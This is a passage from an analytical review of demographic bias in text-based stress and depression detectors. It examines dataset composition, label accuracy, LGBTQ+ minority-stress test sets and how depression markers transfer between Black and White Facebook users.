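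### Twitter data with guessed race and gender

For depression, Aguirre and colleagues estimated who was in two datasets of Twitter users, CLPsych and Multitask. In both, the depressed users were found by searching for tweets in which people said they had a diagnosis. After the researchers dropped people with fewer than 100 tweets, CLPsych had 475 depressed users and 475 controls. Multitask has 1,400 of each, including some of the same users.

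To judge whether the datasets were representative, the researchers estimated the demographics of depressed Twitter users in the US by combining figures on who uses Twitter with depression rates for each group. One national survey found no racial difference in depression, while another found it 1.25 times as common among White adults. With either survey's figures, Hispanic users were the most underrepresented group and White users were overrepresented. The part of CLPsych used for training included no Hispanic men. Black users were underrepresented in Multitask. Women were overrepresented in both datasets, even after accounting for their depression rate, which is almost twice that of men.

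But the datasets didn't record race, and the gender labels came from an outdated model, so Aguirre and colleagues used classifiers to infer both from the words in people's tweets. In its developers' tests, the race classifier was right 82.3% of the time. The gender classifier scored 83.3%. Errors at this rate can make results for a small group unreliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are Hispanic, and a classifier correctly labels 41 of them but also labels 4% of the other 950 as Hispanic. That adds 38 people, so nearly half of the users labelled Hispanic aren't Hispanic, and a detector's accuracy on this group is a poor measure of its accuracy on Hispanic users.

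The classifier may also have mislabelled some of the Hispanic users who appear to be missing. Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* that classifiers of this kind do poorly on tweets by Asian and Hispanic people. To reduce errors, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users whose group the classifier predicted with above 95% probability, which probably favours people whose writing is typical of their group. They also tried two other methods, one of which guessed race and gender from users' names, and the depression classifiers performed similarly. The overall skew is probably real, but the exact shares are rough.

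The race classifier had four categories, with none for multiracial people, and the gender classifier had two. The researchers had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users for some analyses because there were so few of them.

### Clinical data has gaps too

Hospital records and interviews often include demographic information, but the numbers for some groups can be too small to use. *Before the Labels* (2026) examines a dataset for detecting suicidality in hospital notes. Of the dataset's 486 admissions, 339 were for White patients, 22 for Black patients, 18 for Hispanic patients and 9 for Asian patients, while 76 had no usable information on race. The researchers decided not to report racial comparisons. They also found that the gender field was unreliable. Its documentation defines gender as genetic sex, but the entry for the one transgender patient didn't fit that definition.

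Researchers may also drop small groups during analysis. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues interviewed 73 people for *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* and excluded any group of fewer than five from the relevant comparison. That removed two Hispanic people and four people of other races from the racial analysis, and two non-binary people from the gender analysis. The exclusion was reasonable, because two people are too few to estimate an error rate. But it means that the finding of no significant unfairness in the dataset's composition doesn't apply to the groups most likely to have a problem.

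The wider field has similar gaps. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets of interviews, medical notes, essays and other text. More than 60% were in English alone, and none was in a language with few digital resources. The datasets reported gender and age most often, and race and ethnicity less often. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* (Straw and Callison-Burch, 2020), covered 52 papers. Two included a table of demographics, and none gave a model's results for each demographic group.

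Mori and colleagues describe a better dataset, from a University of Maryland project that asked patients about the biggest source of stress in their lives. It has 2,607 answers from people whose demographic details are available, including 277 from Latino, 246 from Asian and 221 from Black respondents. About two-thirds of the answers are from White people, but the other groups are large enough to study.

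### What goes wrong when labels miss people

Even a representative dataset can be misleading if its labels are less accurate for some groups. Suppose a minority group in the test data has 200 people who are truly stressed. The labels mark 140 of them as stressed and the other 60 as not stressed. A detector trained on similar labels flags 112 of the 140 but only 15 of the 60.

| Truly stressed people | Labelled stressed | Labelled not stressed | Total |
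|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 45 | 73 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Sensitivity measured against the labels is 112 of 140, or 80%, but the true sensitivity is 127 of 200, or 63.5%. The detector also found 15 stressed people who were labeled as not stressed, so they count as false alarms. If it also flags 40 people who aren't stressed, its measured positive predictive value is 67%, but the true value is 76%. A developer who tried to remove those 15 false alarms would make the detector worse at finding stressed people.

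Now suppose the majority also has 200 stressed people, but 190 of them are labeled as stressed. The detector flags 152 of those and 2 of the other 10. Measured sensitivity is again 80%, so the detector appears equally good for both groups, but it finds 77% of stressed people in the majority and 63.5% in the minority. More testing against the same labels would not reveal this difference. The auditor needs a better measure of stress for at least a sample of each group, including people labeled as not stressed.

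### How each kind of label can fail

**Annotators.** Annotators may misjudge a writer from another community. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Three of the 12 annotators were African Americans who spoke AAVE. They generally saw more emotion in the tweets than the other nine did, and the groups differed significantly on sadness, anger and fear. But the other nine saw disgust more often in tweets with a lot of AAVE.

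Models seem to reproduce the outsiders' view. The four best models that Dorn and colleagues tested usually agreed more with the outsiders than with the AAVE speakers. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets with little AAVE and 60% of tweets with a lot. The 60% figure is based on the AAVE speakers' judgement of which tweets were angry.

This is good reason to worry about Dreaddit's labels, but the evidence is indirect. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, the study measured emotions rather than stress, and three people can't speak for all AAVE speakers. One or two people labelled each AAVE-heavy tweet, against an average of 3.4 for the rest, which may account for some of the difference in error rates. It's also unclear how such misreadings would affect stress labels, since an annotator who misses sadness might also miss stress, while one who sees anger in a joke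 might label it as stress.

**Self-disclosure.** CLPsych and Multitask label people as depressed only if they tweeted about having a diagnosis, and rates of both diagnosis and disclosure can differ between groups. For example, if 60% of 1,000 depressed people in one group have a diagnosis and 5% of those disclose it, the dataset gains 30 positive examples. If the rates are 40% and 2% in another group of 1,000 depressed people, it gains 8. The second group then supplies only 21% of the positive examples, despite having half of the depressed people. Depressed people who don't disclose a diagnosis may also be picked as controls, as Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge. The original researchers checked that disclosures looked genuine, but they didn't verify the diagnoses.

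Stress isn't a diagnosis that people can disclose, but Turcan and McKeown mention earlier work that identified stress by hashtags or phrases such as "I feel stressed". This method doesn't require a doctor's diagnosis, but it still misses anyone who wouldn't describe their stress that way.

**Questionnaires.** A questionnaire is a better guide to felt stress because it asks people directly how they feel. But people who feel equally bad may answer differently depending on their group. If they answer the same way, the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which researchers test in stages. They check whether the questions measure the same underlying thing in each group, then whether each question is equally closely tied to it, and then whether people choose a given answer at the same level of symptoms. The strictest stage also requires the leftover variation in the answers to be equal across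 groups.

The PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression, does well on these tests. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* examined answers from 23,182 people in six ethnic groups in the Netherlands, including people of Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. The questionnaire passed even the strictest stage. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox, 2024) found no difference between two groups of multiracial Americans, though younger generations were more likely to report thoughts of death or self-harm.

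The tests behind these results compare how the nine answers relate to each other, so they would not detect it if everyone in one group understated all their symptoms by a similar amount. The pattern would stay the same, and the group would look less depressed. Even a questionnaire that works equally well for everyone can give worse positive labels in groups where depression is less common. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* reports that in the PHQ-9's original study, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for major depression. At that accuracy, 29% of the positive labels would be wrong in a group where 25% of people are depressed, and 55% would be wrong in a group where 10% are.

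The evidence is weaker for stress. The most widely used questionnaire is the Perceived Stress Scale, which asks whether people find their situation threatening and feel unable to cope. Researchers have validated it in many countries, but *Stress beyond coping* notes that earlier studies of Indigenous people in Canada and the US used it without checking that it suited the participants' cultures. In one study, the researchers assumed it would because others had validated it elsewhere. A developer who uses the scale to label texts shouldn't rely on the PHQ-9's good results.

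**Clinicians.** Clinicians' diagnoses can be biased, even though many people treat them as the gold standard. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that the racial skew in psychosis diagnoses mentioned earlier persists even in structured interviews. Straw and Callison-Burch cite research showing that, when patients have the same trauma symptoms, clinicians are more likely to diagnose women with personality disorder and men with PTSD. A model trained on such diagnoses would learn the same biases.

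Diagnoses in medical records also depend on access to care. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) used records from a children's hospital in Cincinnati and counted a child as having anxiety if their record ever contained any of a list of diagnostic codes. Of the 84,426 children who qualified, 73,288 had a clinical note from more than 30 days before the diagnosis. A detector meant to find anxiety early could learn nothing from the other 13%, who may well have had less contact with doctors before they were diagnosed.

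The choice of label can greatly change the results. In Jiang and colleagues' interviews, clinicians found a current or recent mental health condition in 51 of 73 people (70%). By the PHQ-9, 24 of the 67 people with scores (36%) had depression. The two labels cover different conditions, so both figures could be right, but a detector trained on one label would learn to detect something different from a detector trained on the other. Puspo and colleagues found that most papers don't explain their choice of measure.

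### Documenting a dataset

An auditor can check much of this only if the people who built the dataset documented it. A datasheet records this information by answering a standard set of questions, such as why they built the dataset and how they collected the data. The original version has 56 questions, and the Healthsheet, which adapts it for medical data, has 83.

The most thorough guidance for health data comes from STANDING Together, a project that consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. They warn that small groups can be hidden in a category called "other", or left out because they don't fit the main categories. They advise creators to explain any recommendation they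 can't meet, and users to treat missing information as a limitation of the dataset. By that standard, the lack of information about who wrote Dreaddit's posts is a limitation, even though the paper describes the labelling in detail.

In practice, few people document health datasets this way. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five documentation formats with the 51 pieces of information in STANDING Together's recommendations. The Healthsheet covered the most, with 29. None of the five covered bias introduced by labelling, so a developer could fill in any of them completely and leave out the problems described above. Heinke and colleagues found 176 datasheets in use, only 11 of them for health datasets, and just two Healthsheets. Some organisations may keep such documents private. The work involved is another likely reason, since the team's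 own Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months.

A dataset that links posts about distress to people's race and sexual orientation would help an auditor, but it could harm those people if it leaked. Asking volunteers to share these details seems better than guessing them from the posts of people who never agreed to take part.

### Filling gaps with synthetic text

If a group has too few examples, a developer could ask a language model to write more. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (Arcan and Niland, 2025) used synthetic text when training on clinical interviews, and one of its stress detectors reached an F1 of 88.4%. The synthetic text was used to correct an imbalance between people with and without a condition, so the result doesn't show that synthetic text can replace missing data from a minority group.

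Mori and colleagues had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write 3,120 posts in the voice of depressed people of a stated race and gender, with 780 for each of four racial groups. They compared the posts with the answers from the Maryland project. Eight broad topics, such as work, money and health, appeared in both, but some matched more closely than others. On a similarity measure where random words score 0.75, money scored 0.94 but family only 0.78.

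Some of the differences would matter for a detector. Money worries were more common among women in the real answers, but among men in the synthetic posts. The synthetic posts never mentioned suicide or self-harm, perhaps because of restrictions on the model. They did mention racism, police violence and immigration, which weren't among the topics in the real answers. These are real sources of stress, so the model may have picked up on something the survey missed, or it may have been writing what it associates with a label like "African American". It isn't possible to tell which from the comparison. Mori and colleagues advise against using their posts to supplement human data because this could reinforce biases.

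Newer models would probably write more convincing posts, but a convincing post can still be wrong about how a group expresses stress. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of mental health patients simulated by language models, cautions that results obtained by stating a person's identity outright may not hold when it is only implied. It also notes that the category "Asian" combines populations that report physical symptoms differently. Synthetic text can add variety if the model can already imitate how a group writes, but it can't reveal a pattern that nobody has observed. The label on each post also comes from the developer's instructions, not from measuring a real person's stress. Synthetic text should therefore stay out of the test data.

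### Questions an auditor should be able to answer

1. Who wrote the texts, including combinations such as Hispanic men? Did they state their own race and gender, or did someone guess?
2. How many stressed and unstressed examples does each group have, as numbers rather than percentages?
3. Whom did the method of collection leave out, such as people without a diagnosis or those who write in another language?
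4. Do the labels refer to felt stress, expressed stress, a diagnosis or contact with a doctor?
5. If annotators assigned the labels, did any belong to the groups whose writing they judged, and did they agree with the others?
6. Has anyone checked the labels against a better measure in each group, including among people labelled as not stressed?
7. Which examples did the developer remove, and did some groups lose more than others?
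8. How much of the text is synthetic, and has anyone compared it with what members of the group actually write?

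## Test the detector on minority groups' own accounts of stress

An audit of the training data can show that a group is missing, but measuring how many errors this causes requires running the detector on text that members of the group wrote. Ivey and Gauch ran the most direct test of stress detectors on a minority group so far, using posts from an LGBTQ+ forum. Every detector they tried scored worse on these posts than on Dreaddit. But the posts are labeled for minority stress, not stress in general, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the detectors miss stressed LGBTQ+ people.

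### The test posts

The posts come from *The Language of LGBTQ+ Minority Stress Experiences on Social Media*, by Saha, Kim and colleagues (2019). They collected 12,645 posts written between January 2016 and May 2018 on r/lgbt, a large Reddit forum, and labelled a random 350 by hand. Their categories follow Meyer's model: acts of prejudice, fear of rejection (including hiding one's identity) and contempt for oneself. They found minority stress in 145 of the 350 posts, or 41%.

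These labels are more consistent than Dreaddit's. Two researchers labelled the first 50 posts and agreed with a kappa of 0.91. One of them labelled the remaining 300, so most of the labels are one person's judgement, though the other agreed on 90% of a sample of 50. Several members of the team are LGBTQ+ themselves.

The label is also narrow. A post is labeled positive only if the writer has minority stress now, so posts about a friend's abuse, or about years in the closet that the writer has put behind them, are negatives. Posts about ordinary stress are negatives too, such as one by a lesbian student who can't sleep because of her exams.

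### How far the scores fell

Ivey and Gauch trained four simple detectors on Dreaddit, each built on a different language model: BERT, a retrained version of it called RoBERTa, and versions of both that were trained further on text from mental health forums. They used 175 of Saha's posts to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the detectors on the other 175. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

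| Language model | F1, Dreaddit | F1, LGBTQ+ posts | Accuracy, Dreaddit | Accuracy, LGBTQ+ posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.70 | 69.85 | 77.95 | 70.88 |
| RoBERTa | 78.18 | 74.88 | 78.37 | 75.09 |
| MentalBERT | 76.03 | 73.49 | 76.88 | 73.56 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 79.35 | 73.33 | 79.39 | 73.95 |

F1 fell by 2.54 to 7.85 points. A developer with no LGBTQ+ posts to tune on might see a larger fall, because these settings worked best on such posts.

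### Reasons to doubt the size of the fall

Some of the fall in F1 occurs because positives are rarer in Saha's posts (41%) than in Dreaddit's segments (about 52%), which lowers F1 regardless of who wrote the posts. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% on both sets would have an F1 of 78.9% on Dreaddit and 74.3% on Saha's posts. That 4.6-point difference is larger than the fall for two of the four detectors. Accuracy is a fairer comparison here because it would change by only about half a point for the same hypothetical detector. The four detectors' accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.1 points, so prevalence can't explain all of the decline in performance.

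Chance might explain the rest. With 175 posts, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 74% is about 6.5 points either way. All four detectors did worse, but their results aren't independent evidence, because an unusually hard set of posts would lower the accuracy of all four. The two halves of Saha's data show how much the choice of posts can affect accuracy. MentalRoBERTa's accuracy was 68.4% on the half used for tuning and 74.0% on the half used for testing, though a model would normally do better on the posts it was tuned on.

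The narrow label is a bigger problem. Suppose that 10 of the roughly 100 negative posts in the test half express ordinary stress, and the detector flags 8 of them. If the label covered stress of any kind, the detector would be right on those 8 and wrong on the other 2. Saha's labels reverse that, which lowers its accuracy by 3.4 points, about as much as RoBERTa and MentalBERT lost. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the negatives express ordinary stress, but Saha and colleagues describe several that probably do. In one, which their own classifier wrongly flagged, the writer had become "lonely and depressed" while hiding their sexuality but was mainly asking for advice.

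If the label is to blame, the detectors should have raised more false alarms on the LGBTQ+ posts without missing more of the positives. Ivey and Gauch don't report sensitivity, but it can be worked out roughly from their other figures. If *e* is the share of posts the detector got wrong, then:

true positives, as a share of all posts = F1 × *e* / (2 × (1 − F1))

For MentalRoBERTa on Dreaddit, this gives 0.396, and dividing by the 52.3% of segments that are positive gives a sensitivity of 76%. The same calculation for the LGBTQ+ posts gives 86%, but specificity falls from 83% on Dreaddit to 65%. The other three detectors also have higher sensitivity and lower specificity on the LGBTQ+ posts.

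This estimate is uncertain because the published scores are not fully consistent with each other. Another model in the paper has an F1 of 75.55% and an accuracy of 68.58%, which is possible only if at least 48.5% of the test posts were positive. If the share was 48.5%, MentalRoBERTa's sensitivity and specificity on the LGBTQ+ posts were both 74%, and its sensitivity was about the same as on Dreaddit. Even then, false alarms account for most of the fall in accuracy.

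So the study is decent evidence that detectors trained on Dreaddit behave differently on LGBTQ+ posts, but weak evidence that they miss stress more often in LGBTQ+ people. They still might, because labellers may have overlooked some stress in the posts and the detectors may have missed it too.

### Adding emotion to the detector

Ivey and Gauch also tested a possible remedy, training detectors on emotion as well as stress, with designs from *Emotion-Infused Models for Explainable Psychological Stress Detection* (Turcan, Muresan and McKeown, 2021). Stressed people often express fear, sadness or anger, and far more text is labelled for emotion than for stress. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, has 58,009 examples, while Dreaddit has 3,553. The added training might therefore make a detector rely less on the particular wording of Dreaddit's posts.

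The design that did best works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on GoEmotions to recognise six basic emotions, plus neutral.
2. This model labels the emotions in Dreaddit's posts.
3. A second model learns from Dreaddit to predict both stress and these emotion labels. It has a separate classification layer for each task, but both layers use the same underlying language model.

Training the second model reduces a weighted sum of its errors on the two tasks:

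L = λ L_stress + (1 − λ) L_emotion

If λ is 0.7, the stress error is 0.4 and the emotion error is 0.9, then L is 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55. With λ at 1, the model would be an ordinary stress detector, but Ivey and Gauch capped λ at 0.9, so emotion always had some influence.

Turcan and colleagues had found that this design did not significantly improve on plain BERT on Dreaddit, but it raised F1 with all four language models on the LGBTQ+ posts.

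| Language model | F1, stress only | F1, with emotion | Accuracy, stress only | Accuracy, with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.85 | 75.55 | 70.88 | 68.58 |
| RoBERTa | 74.88 | 75.16 | 75.09 | 69.35 |
| MentalBERT | 73.49 | 75.58 | 73.56 | 72.99 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 73.33 | 78.53 | 73.95 | 74.52 |

The best F1, 78.53%, is nearly as high as the simple MentalRoBERTa detector's 79.35% on Dreaddit. Ivey and Gauch write that 13 of their 16 detectors scored lower than this on ordinary stress, but their table shows 10.

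But accuracy rose with only one of the four language models, and by just 0.6 points, probably because the new detectors flag more posts. For example, if 41 of 100 posts are positive, a detector that flags 33 of the positives and 15 of the negatives has an F1 of 74% and an accuracy of 77%. One that flags 40 of the positives and 25 of the negatives has a higher F1, 75%, but a lower accuracy, 74%. It finds seven more positive posts but raises ten more false alarms. A clinic that only sends a friendly message might accept that, but one with 12 counselling places might not. A clinic could also get a similar result from the original detector by lowering the threshold, so a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same specificity and compare their sensitivity.

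Ivey and Gauch also report beating the previous best model, Saha's own classifier, which was trained on minority stress posts and had an F1 of 75%. The two models' accuracies are nearly equal, at 75% for Saha's and 74.5% for theirs. The F1 scores probably aren't comparable, because Saha's team seems to have averaged its scores over both classes, while Ivey and Gauch describe an F1 for the positive class alone. The evidence for this averaging is that recall matches accuracy at its lowest, highest and average values in Saha's results.

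### Whether emotion explains the result

Ivey and Gauch offer two explanations for why emotion helps. The first is that it makes up for a lack of training examples. They retrained their detectors on smaller parts of Dreaddit's training data and tested every version on the same 715 Dreaddit segments. With all 2,122 training examples, the detectors with and without emotion both had F1 scores around 80%. With half of the examples, the detectors without emotion fell to between 77.4% and 78.1%, while those with emotion stayed at 80% or more.

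This is useful to a developer with little data, but it doesn't test the detector on a minority group. Removing half of Dreaddit leaves fewer examples of the same kind of writing. A group missing from the training data might write differently, and the experiment doesn't test whether emotion helps in that case.

The second explanation is that LGBTQ+ people express different emotions. Ivey and Gauch used a model to label the emotions in both datasets and found that they differed clearly between the datasets, but little between stressed and unstressed posts within either one. The difference between the datasets may reflect the choice of forums. Dreaddit's forums are mostly about problems, while people also go to r/lgbt to share good news or ask for dating advice. A fair comparison would use posts by LGBTQ+ and other writers from the same forum.

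The second finding is hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same data. Turcan and colleagues also used a model to sort Dreaddit posts into fear, sadness and joy, then compared the results with the stress labels. About 97% of the fearful posts were labelled as stressed, compared with 71% of the sad ones and 14% of the joyful ones. The two teams used different emotion categories, and the newer result came from a fairly inaccurate model, with an average F1 of 61% across emotions. Stress and emotion are probably more closely linked than the newer result suggests.

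Ivey and Gauch also tried two other designs that learn from the same emotion data, and the results cast doubt on whether knowledge of emotion is what helped. If it were, these designs should have benefited too. Training on emotion first and stress afterwards lowered F1 on the LGBTQ+ posts with all four language models. Alternating between the two tasks raised F1 with two models and lowered it with the other two.

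### Detectors trained on minority stress

A developer could train a detector directly on minority stress instead of adapting a general stress detector. Early attempts had little human-labelled data. *Classifying Minority Stress Disclosure on Social Media with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory* (Cascalheira, Hamdi and colleagues, 2022) reported an average accuracy of 65% on the full set of 12,645 r/lgbt posts, but only 350 of those had human labels. Saha's classifier, which is wrong about a quarter of the time, had labelled the rest, so a model trained on them mostly learns to imitate that classifier.

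*The LGBTQ+ Minority Stress on Social Media (MiSSoM) Dataset* (Cascalheira, Chapagain and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, better dataset of 5,789 posts and comments from forums for lesbian, bisexual, transgender and other LGBTQ+ people. A team of nine, including clinicians and LGBTQ+ community members, labelled the posts and comments and met weekly for well over a year to settle disagreements. *Advancing minority stress detection with transformers* (Chapagain, Cascalheira and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of language models on this dataset and on Saha's. It uses 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and averages the results of five runs.

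The scores look high. On the newer dataset, the model BART had the best F1 (0.859), followed by RoBERTa (0.856). Chapagain and colleagues conclude that models do better with a graph that links posts to the words they contain and words to each other. But RoBERTa with a graph scored 0.854, slightly less than RoBERTa alone in another of their tables.

These F1 scores are averages over both classes, weighted by size, and only about 21% of the posts are positive. A model that never flagged anyone would score 0.69. One of the models, GPT-2, got exactly that, along with the precision and recall that such a model would have. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o with ten labelled examples in its instructions, scored 0.74, which sounds respectable. These are its answers on the test posts:

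| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stress | 27 | 159 | 186 |
| No minority stress | 18 | 665 | 683 |
| Total | 45 | 824 | 869 |

GPT-4o detected 27 of the 186 positive cases, a sensitivity of 15%. Its standard F1 for the positive class is 23%. Newer models could do much better, since GPT-4o is well behind current ones, but a developer who reported only a weighted F1 could hide a similar failure.

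Recognizing the stress in many of the missed posts required knowing how the community talks. Chapagain and colleagues give the example of someone who is "keeping it in the vault", meaning that they haven't come out. Other missed posts were sarcastic or mentioned an event without saying why it was upsetting. Saha and colleagues found similar errors in their classifier, which also missed posts with misspelled slurs and posts that phrased distress as a question.

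The weighted scores are most misleading for the kinds of minority stress that are hardest to see. Cascalheira and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.971 for detecting that someone is hiding their identity, using the larger version of their dataset. Only about 2% of the posts had this label, so a model that never flagged a post would also score 0.971. Their support vector machine, one of the models with that F1, also has the same precision and recall as a model that never flags a post. Its high score is therefore no evidence that it can detect concealment.

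A detector trained this way also can't replace a general stress detector. Cascalheira and colleagues told labellers not to count distress unless the writer clearly linked it to minority stress. They also excluded stress that came largely from anti-LGBTQ+ stigma combined with racism or another prejudice. This kept the label specific, but it leaves out some of the people likely to be most stressed. *Social Support–Seeking Strategies on Social Media* cites evidence that Black and Hispanic LGBTQ+ people face more minority stress than White LGBTQ+ people.

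### A test that would settle the question

The easiest next step is to relabel Saha's 350 posts for stress of any kind, using Dreaddit's instructions, then rerun the detectors and report sensitivity and specificity. This might take a few days, and it would show how much of the drop in performance came from the original, narrower label.

A full answer needs new data with a comparison group. LGBTQ+ and other writers should answer the same questions on the same platform and fill in a stress questionnaire the same day, so that the test measures the stress they feel as well as the stress they express. Writers should also state their own identity, because without that information Cascalheira and colleagues had to assume that people in the forums they studied were LGBTQ+ unless they said they were allies. Labellers should record separately whether the writer is stressed and what the stress is about.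 These data would allow three comparisons that the existing data can't support.

| Comparison | A gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ordinary stress, LGBTQ+ writers against others | The detector misreads how the group writes |
| Sensitivity to minority stress against ordinary stress, among LGBTQ+ writers | The detector misses certain sources of stress |
| Specificity, LGBTQ+ writers against others | The detector treats talk about identity as a sign of stress |

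The third comparison needs plenty of positive accounts. *Qualitative development of the daily identity‐related stress and resilience model*, a diary study of LGBTQ+ young people in the southeastern US, collected 1,130 nightly entries, of which 349 described an experience related to the writer's identity. More than two-thirds of those experiences were positive. If words like "gay" and "trans" appeared mostly in unhappy posts in a detector's training data, it might flag many of these positive accounts as stress.

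The test would also need about 290 stressed people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The developer should finalize the model and its threshold before seeing any results. A detector that works well for LGBTQ+ people as a whole may still work poorly for Black transgender women, for example, so the researchers would need to recruit enough people from such subgroups too. All the detector scores reported above come from tests on Reddit posts, nearly all in English, so they may not hold for messages that patients send to a clinic.

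### Consent and the risk of outing people

None of the people whose posts are in these datasets agreed to take part. Saha and colleagues didn't need ethics board approval because the posts were public, and Chapagain and colleagues had an ethics board exemption. But a person who uses a false name to write about being closeted has usually taken care not to be identified, and searching for a quoted sentence might reveal their account. Both teams therefore paraphrased posts instead of quoting them word for word. Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of consent still matters ethically.

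Cascalheira and colleagues reduced the risk by releasing two versions of their data. Anyone can download the first, which has labels and numerical features but not the original text. To get the text, researchers must explain their purpose, provide ethical approval and a plan to protect the data, and agree not to share it.

A flag for minority stress can also suggest that a patient is LGBTQ+, whereas a flag for stress in general reveals little about identity. Ivey and Gauch present their detectors' inability to tell the two apart as a safeguard. A clinic should generally follow their example. It needs to know the source of stress to test the detector, but it doesn't need software to put that source in a patient's record, where a parent or employer might see it. During testing, the clinic can store identity labels separately from patients' records and report only totals, leaving out groups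 so small that someone could recognise a member.

Asking for consent limits the test to volunteers, and people who hide their identity are the least likely to volunteer for a study of LGBTQ+ stress. The test would therefore include few accounts of concealment, which a detector seems most likely to miss. Researchers could let people take part under a pseudonym, without giving a name or address, but would then find it harder to check who was answering.

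Consent also matters when the detector is in use. Saha and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't come out may want help with their stress but not want software to identify its cause. They recommend that people opt in, and that a human expert read any flagged post before anyone acts on it. That expert should also know whether it is safe to contact the person, and how.

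## Check whether signs of distress carry over between racial groups

When a detector does badly on a group that is rare in its training data, collecting more of that group's writing helps only if the writing contains signs of distress that the model can learn. Nobody seems to have tested this for stress in different racial groups. Several teams have tested it for depression, and results differed between groups even with equal amounts of data.

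A developer can check this by training a separate model on each group's writing and testing both models on both groups. If the model trained on White people's writing fails on Black people's writing but the one trained on Black people's writing succeeds, the two groups show distress differently, and adding more Black writers to the training data should help. If both models fail on Black people's writing, the cause is probably the kind of text, the labels or the features the models use, and more data of the same kind may help very little.

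### Facebook posts by Black and White users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, ran this test on Facebook posts. They started with 2,179 Black and White US adults who had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and agreed to share their posts. After dropping people who wrote fewer than 300 words, they matched Black and White participants by gender and age band. This left 868 people, half Black and about three-quarters women, with mild symptoms on average. The median White participant wrote about 14,300 words and the median Black participant about 12,600, so the models had similar amounts of text to learn from.

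The researchers first looked at single signs of depression, such as how often people wrote "I", "me" or "my". To test whether race changes the link between a sign and depression, they fitted an equation of this form, with age and gender as controls:

"I" use = *a* + *b* × severity + *c* × Black + *d* × (severity × Black)

"Black" is 1 for Black participants and 0 for White ones, so the slope is *b* for White participants and *b* + *d* for Black participants. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, while Black participants used it about equally at every level of severity. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain their flat slope.

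Rai and colleagues also examined 23 topics, or clusters of related words, that expressed negative emotion and were linked to depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including self-criticism ("mess", "wreck") and not belonging ("weirdo", "creep"), were linked to depression only in White participants. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race, so some signs may carry over, though a study of this size could easily miss small differences.

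The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores, each using data from people of only one race. One version used short phrases, LIWC word categories and 2,000 topics, and the other used BERT's numerical representations of the text. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
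|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Suppose a clinic used the first model to flag the fifth of people with the highest predicted scores. If scores followed a bell curve, it would catch about 38% of the most depressed fifth of White users and 25% of the most depressed fifth of Black users. Picking people at random would catch 20%. The model is too weak to screen individuals of either race, and for Black users it is barely better than chance.

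With 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is much too large to be luck. The correlation for Black users was no better, at 0.126, when the model was trained on Black users' posts instead, so a clinic would gain nothing by building a separate model for its Black patients from data like this.

### Explanations and objections

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. For pronouns, they point to research suggesting that European Americans tend to think of the self as independent, while Black Americans combine two ways of thinking about it.

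De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Many people hide mental illness in public, and Black people may have more reason to do so because they also face racism. They might write more openly in a text message, in therapy or to a chatbot. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, a senior author of the original study, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the team didn't know the exact reason, but that differences in how people use social media and what they disclose there could be responsible.

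If De Freitas is right, a detector might work better on private messages to a clinic than these figures suggest. But most stress detectors learn from public posts. If Black writers hold back in public, those posts will contain few examples of how they describe distress in private, and adding more public posts won't provide those examples.

De Freitas also notes that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and family structure. Rai and colleagues matched people only on age and gender, so differences in education, for example, could account for part of the gap. Their claim that the matched design rules out other explanations is therefore too strong.

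Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questions the experiment. Models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on, but the model trained on Black users did better on White users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126). Wang finds this hard to explain and says the paper reporting the experiment left out important details, such as the sizes of the training and test sets. That paper's supplement gives some of them, including the number of participants and how the data was split.

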